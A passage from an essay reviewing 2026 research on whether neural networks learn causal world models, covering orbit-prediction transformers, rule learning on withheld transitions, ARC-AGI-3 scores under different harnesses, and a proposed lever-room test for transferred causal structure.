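In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law of gravity.

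Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data. They then varied how many past positions the network could see:

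| Positions visible | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions made better predictions, even though it encoded the forces less accurately. We therefore can't tell from a network's accuracy in the source which description it has learned.

The two descriptions would lead to different predictions after some interventions. If a rocket engine changed the planet's speed halfway round, an ellipse fitted to the earlier positions would be wrong, but the law of force would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would generalise better, but they did not test this. That network would still have trouble with a heavier sun, because every sun in their data had the same mass and two positions are not enough to show that a new sun is heavier.

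### The same data, with and without the rule

Whether a network learns a rule can also depend on how it is trained. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which the actions obey a rule, for example that moving right undoes moving left. They withheld 5% of the transitions, all of which follow from the rule and the other 95%. If moving left from state 2 leads to state 1, a network that has learned the rule should predict that moving right from state 1 leads to state 2.

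Networks trained in the usual way, with every intermediate state visible, did no better than chance on the withheld transitions. Networks trained on the same sequences to predict the result of two moves, without seeing the state in between, got 96% right, averaged over three kinds of rule. Neither method taught the networks that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

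Accuracy also depended on how many steps of inference a transition required. After training on two-move sequences, accuracy was 95% on transitions that follow directly from observed ones, but 49% on those that require working out another missing transition first. Training on four-move sequences raised the 49% to 95%.

Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect when they trained existing language models on family relations. Models trained on sentences that named the person in between ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") got only about 1% of withheld facts right. Models trained on sentences that omitted that person ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera") identified 73% of withheld grandparents. But the models still could not infer who a parent's child was from a statement about who the child's parent was.

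*Internalized Experience* (2026) reports that a network learns a rule less well when it has to learn many others too. Accuracy on the same 200 questions fell from 98.7% to 47.7% when the training data contained 20 types of action instead of 5.

In both studies, the rules stayed the same between training and testing. A network that fails such a test has probably not learned the rules, but one that passes might still fail if a rule changes.

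### Success in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

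With the second harness and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The models in the lever study are older, so their slow start may not be typical of newer models.

Most of the difference between the two scores comes from how much the model could remember of the current game. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Each model had the same training in both conditions, so training doesn't explain either gain.

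A high score therefore shows that a model can learn new rules quickly, but not what it carried over from training. That could be causal knowledge about how keys or guards usually behave, a good general method of experimenting, or familiarity with similar games. Because the model collects its own data in the target, the score does not separate the value of those data from the value of the source.

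ARC Prize also describes the programs Astra wrote in a maze game with guards, under a third harness that let it run code. Astra first wrote a program for navigation, later added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these programs form an explicit model of the game with separate parts, although Astra built it while playing. ARC Prize says that Astra meets the benchmark's aim of building causal world models efficiently, but cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real problems.

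### How far the theorems apply

The theorems on robust agents apply only to agents that perform well after every shift in a large set, or on a wide range of goals. None of these experiments shows that a model meets this condition, so GPT-5.2's failure to benefit from earlier solutions is consistent with the theorems. The orbit network is not a counterexample either, since it only had to predict positions in solar systems like those in its training data. Similarly, a network can produce legal Othello moves without distinguishing between two boards that allow the same moves.

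Astra's success also does not imply that it has a full causal model of each game. In each level, it has to reach one goal under one set of rules, and an agent can often do that while knowing little about the parts of the game it does not pass through.

### A test for transferred structure

A small change to the lever task would measure transfer more directly. In a new room, the experimenter shows the player one solution, say the left lever followed by the top lever. Both structures allow this. The player then has to say which of two untried sequences will open the door:

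- left, then right, which works only in a common-cause room;
- right, then top, which works only in a common-effect room.

Nothing in the new room favours either answer, so a player with no relevant experience will be right half the time. A player that has carried over the structure should give the answer that fits the rooms it practised in. Some players should practise the other structure, as in 2018, and some new rooms should look completely different, such as ones with valves and a tank instead of levers and a door.

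A player could pass this part by remembering only that solutions share their first or last step, so the experimenter should also change a mechanism. Suppose a technician permanently frees the top lever. A player can't predict what happens next from a list of winning sequences, but can from a causal model. The top lever now unlocks the door without the left one, while in a common-cause room the right lever still works only after the left one.

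The player should make each prediction before touching anything, because fast learning in the new room could otherwise be mistaken for transfer. Repeating this for every mechanism would show which parts of the causal structure the player has learned. Researchers could test the orbit networks in the same way, by adding a rocket engine that changes a planet's speed in some simulations and making the sun heavier in others.
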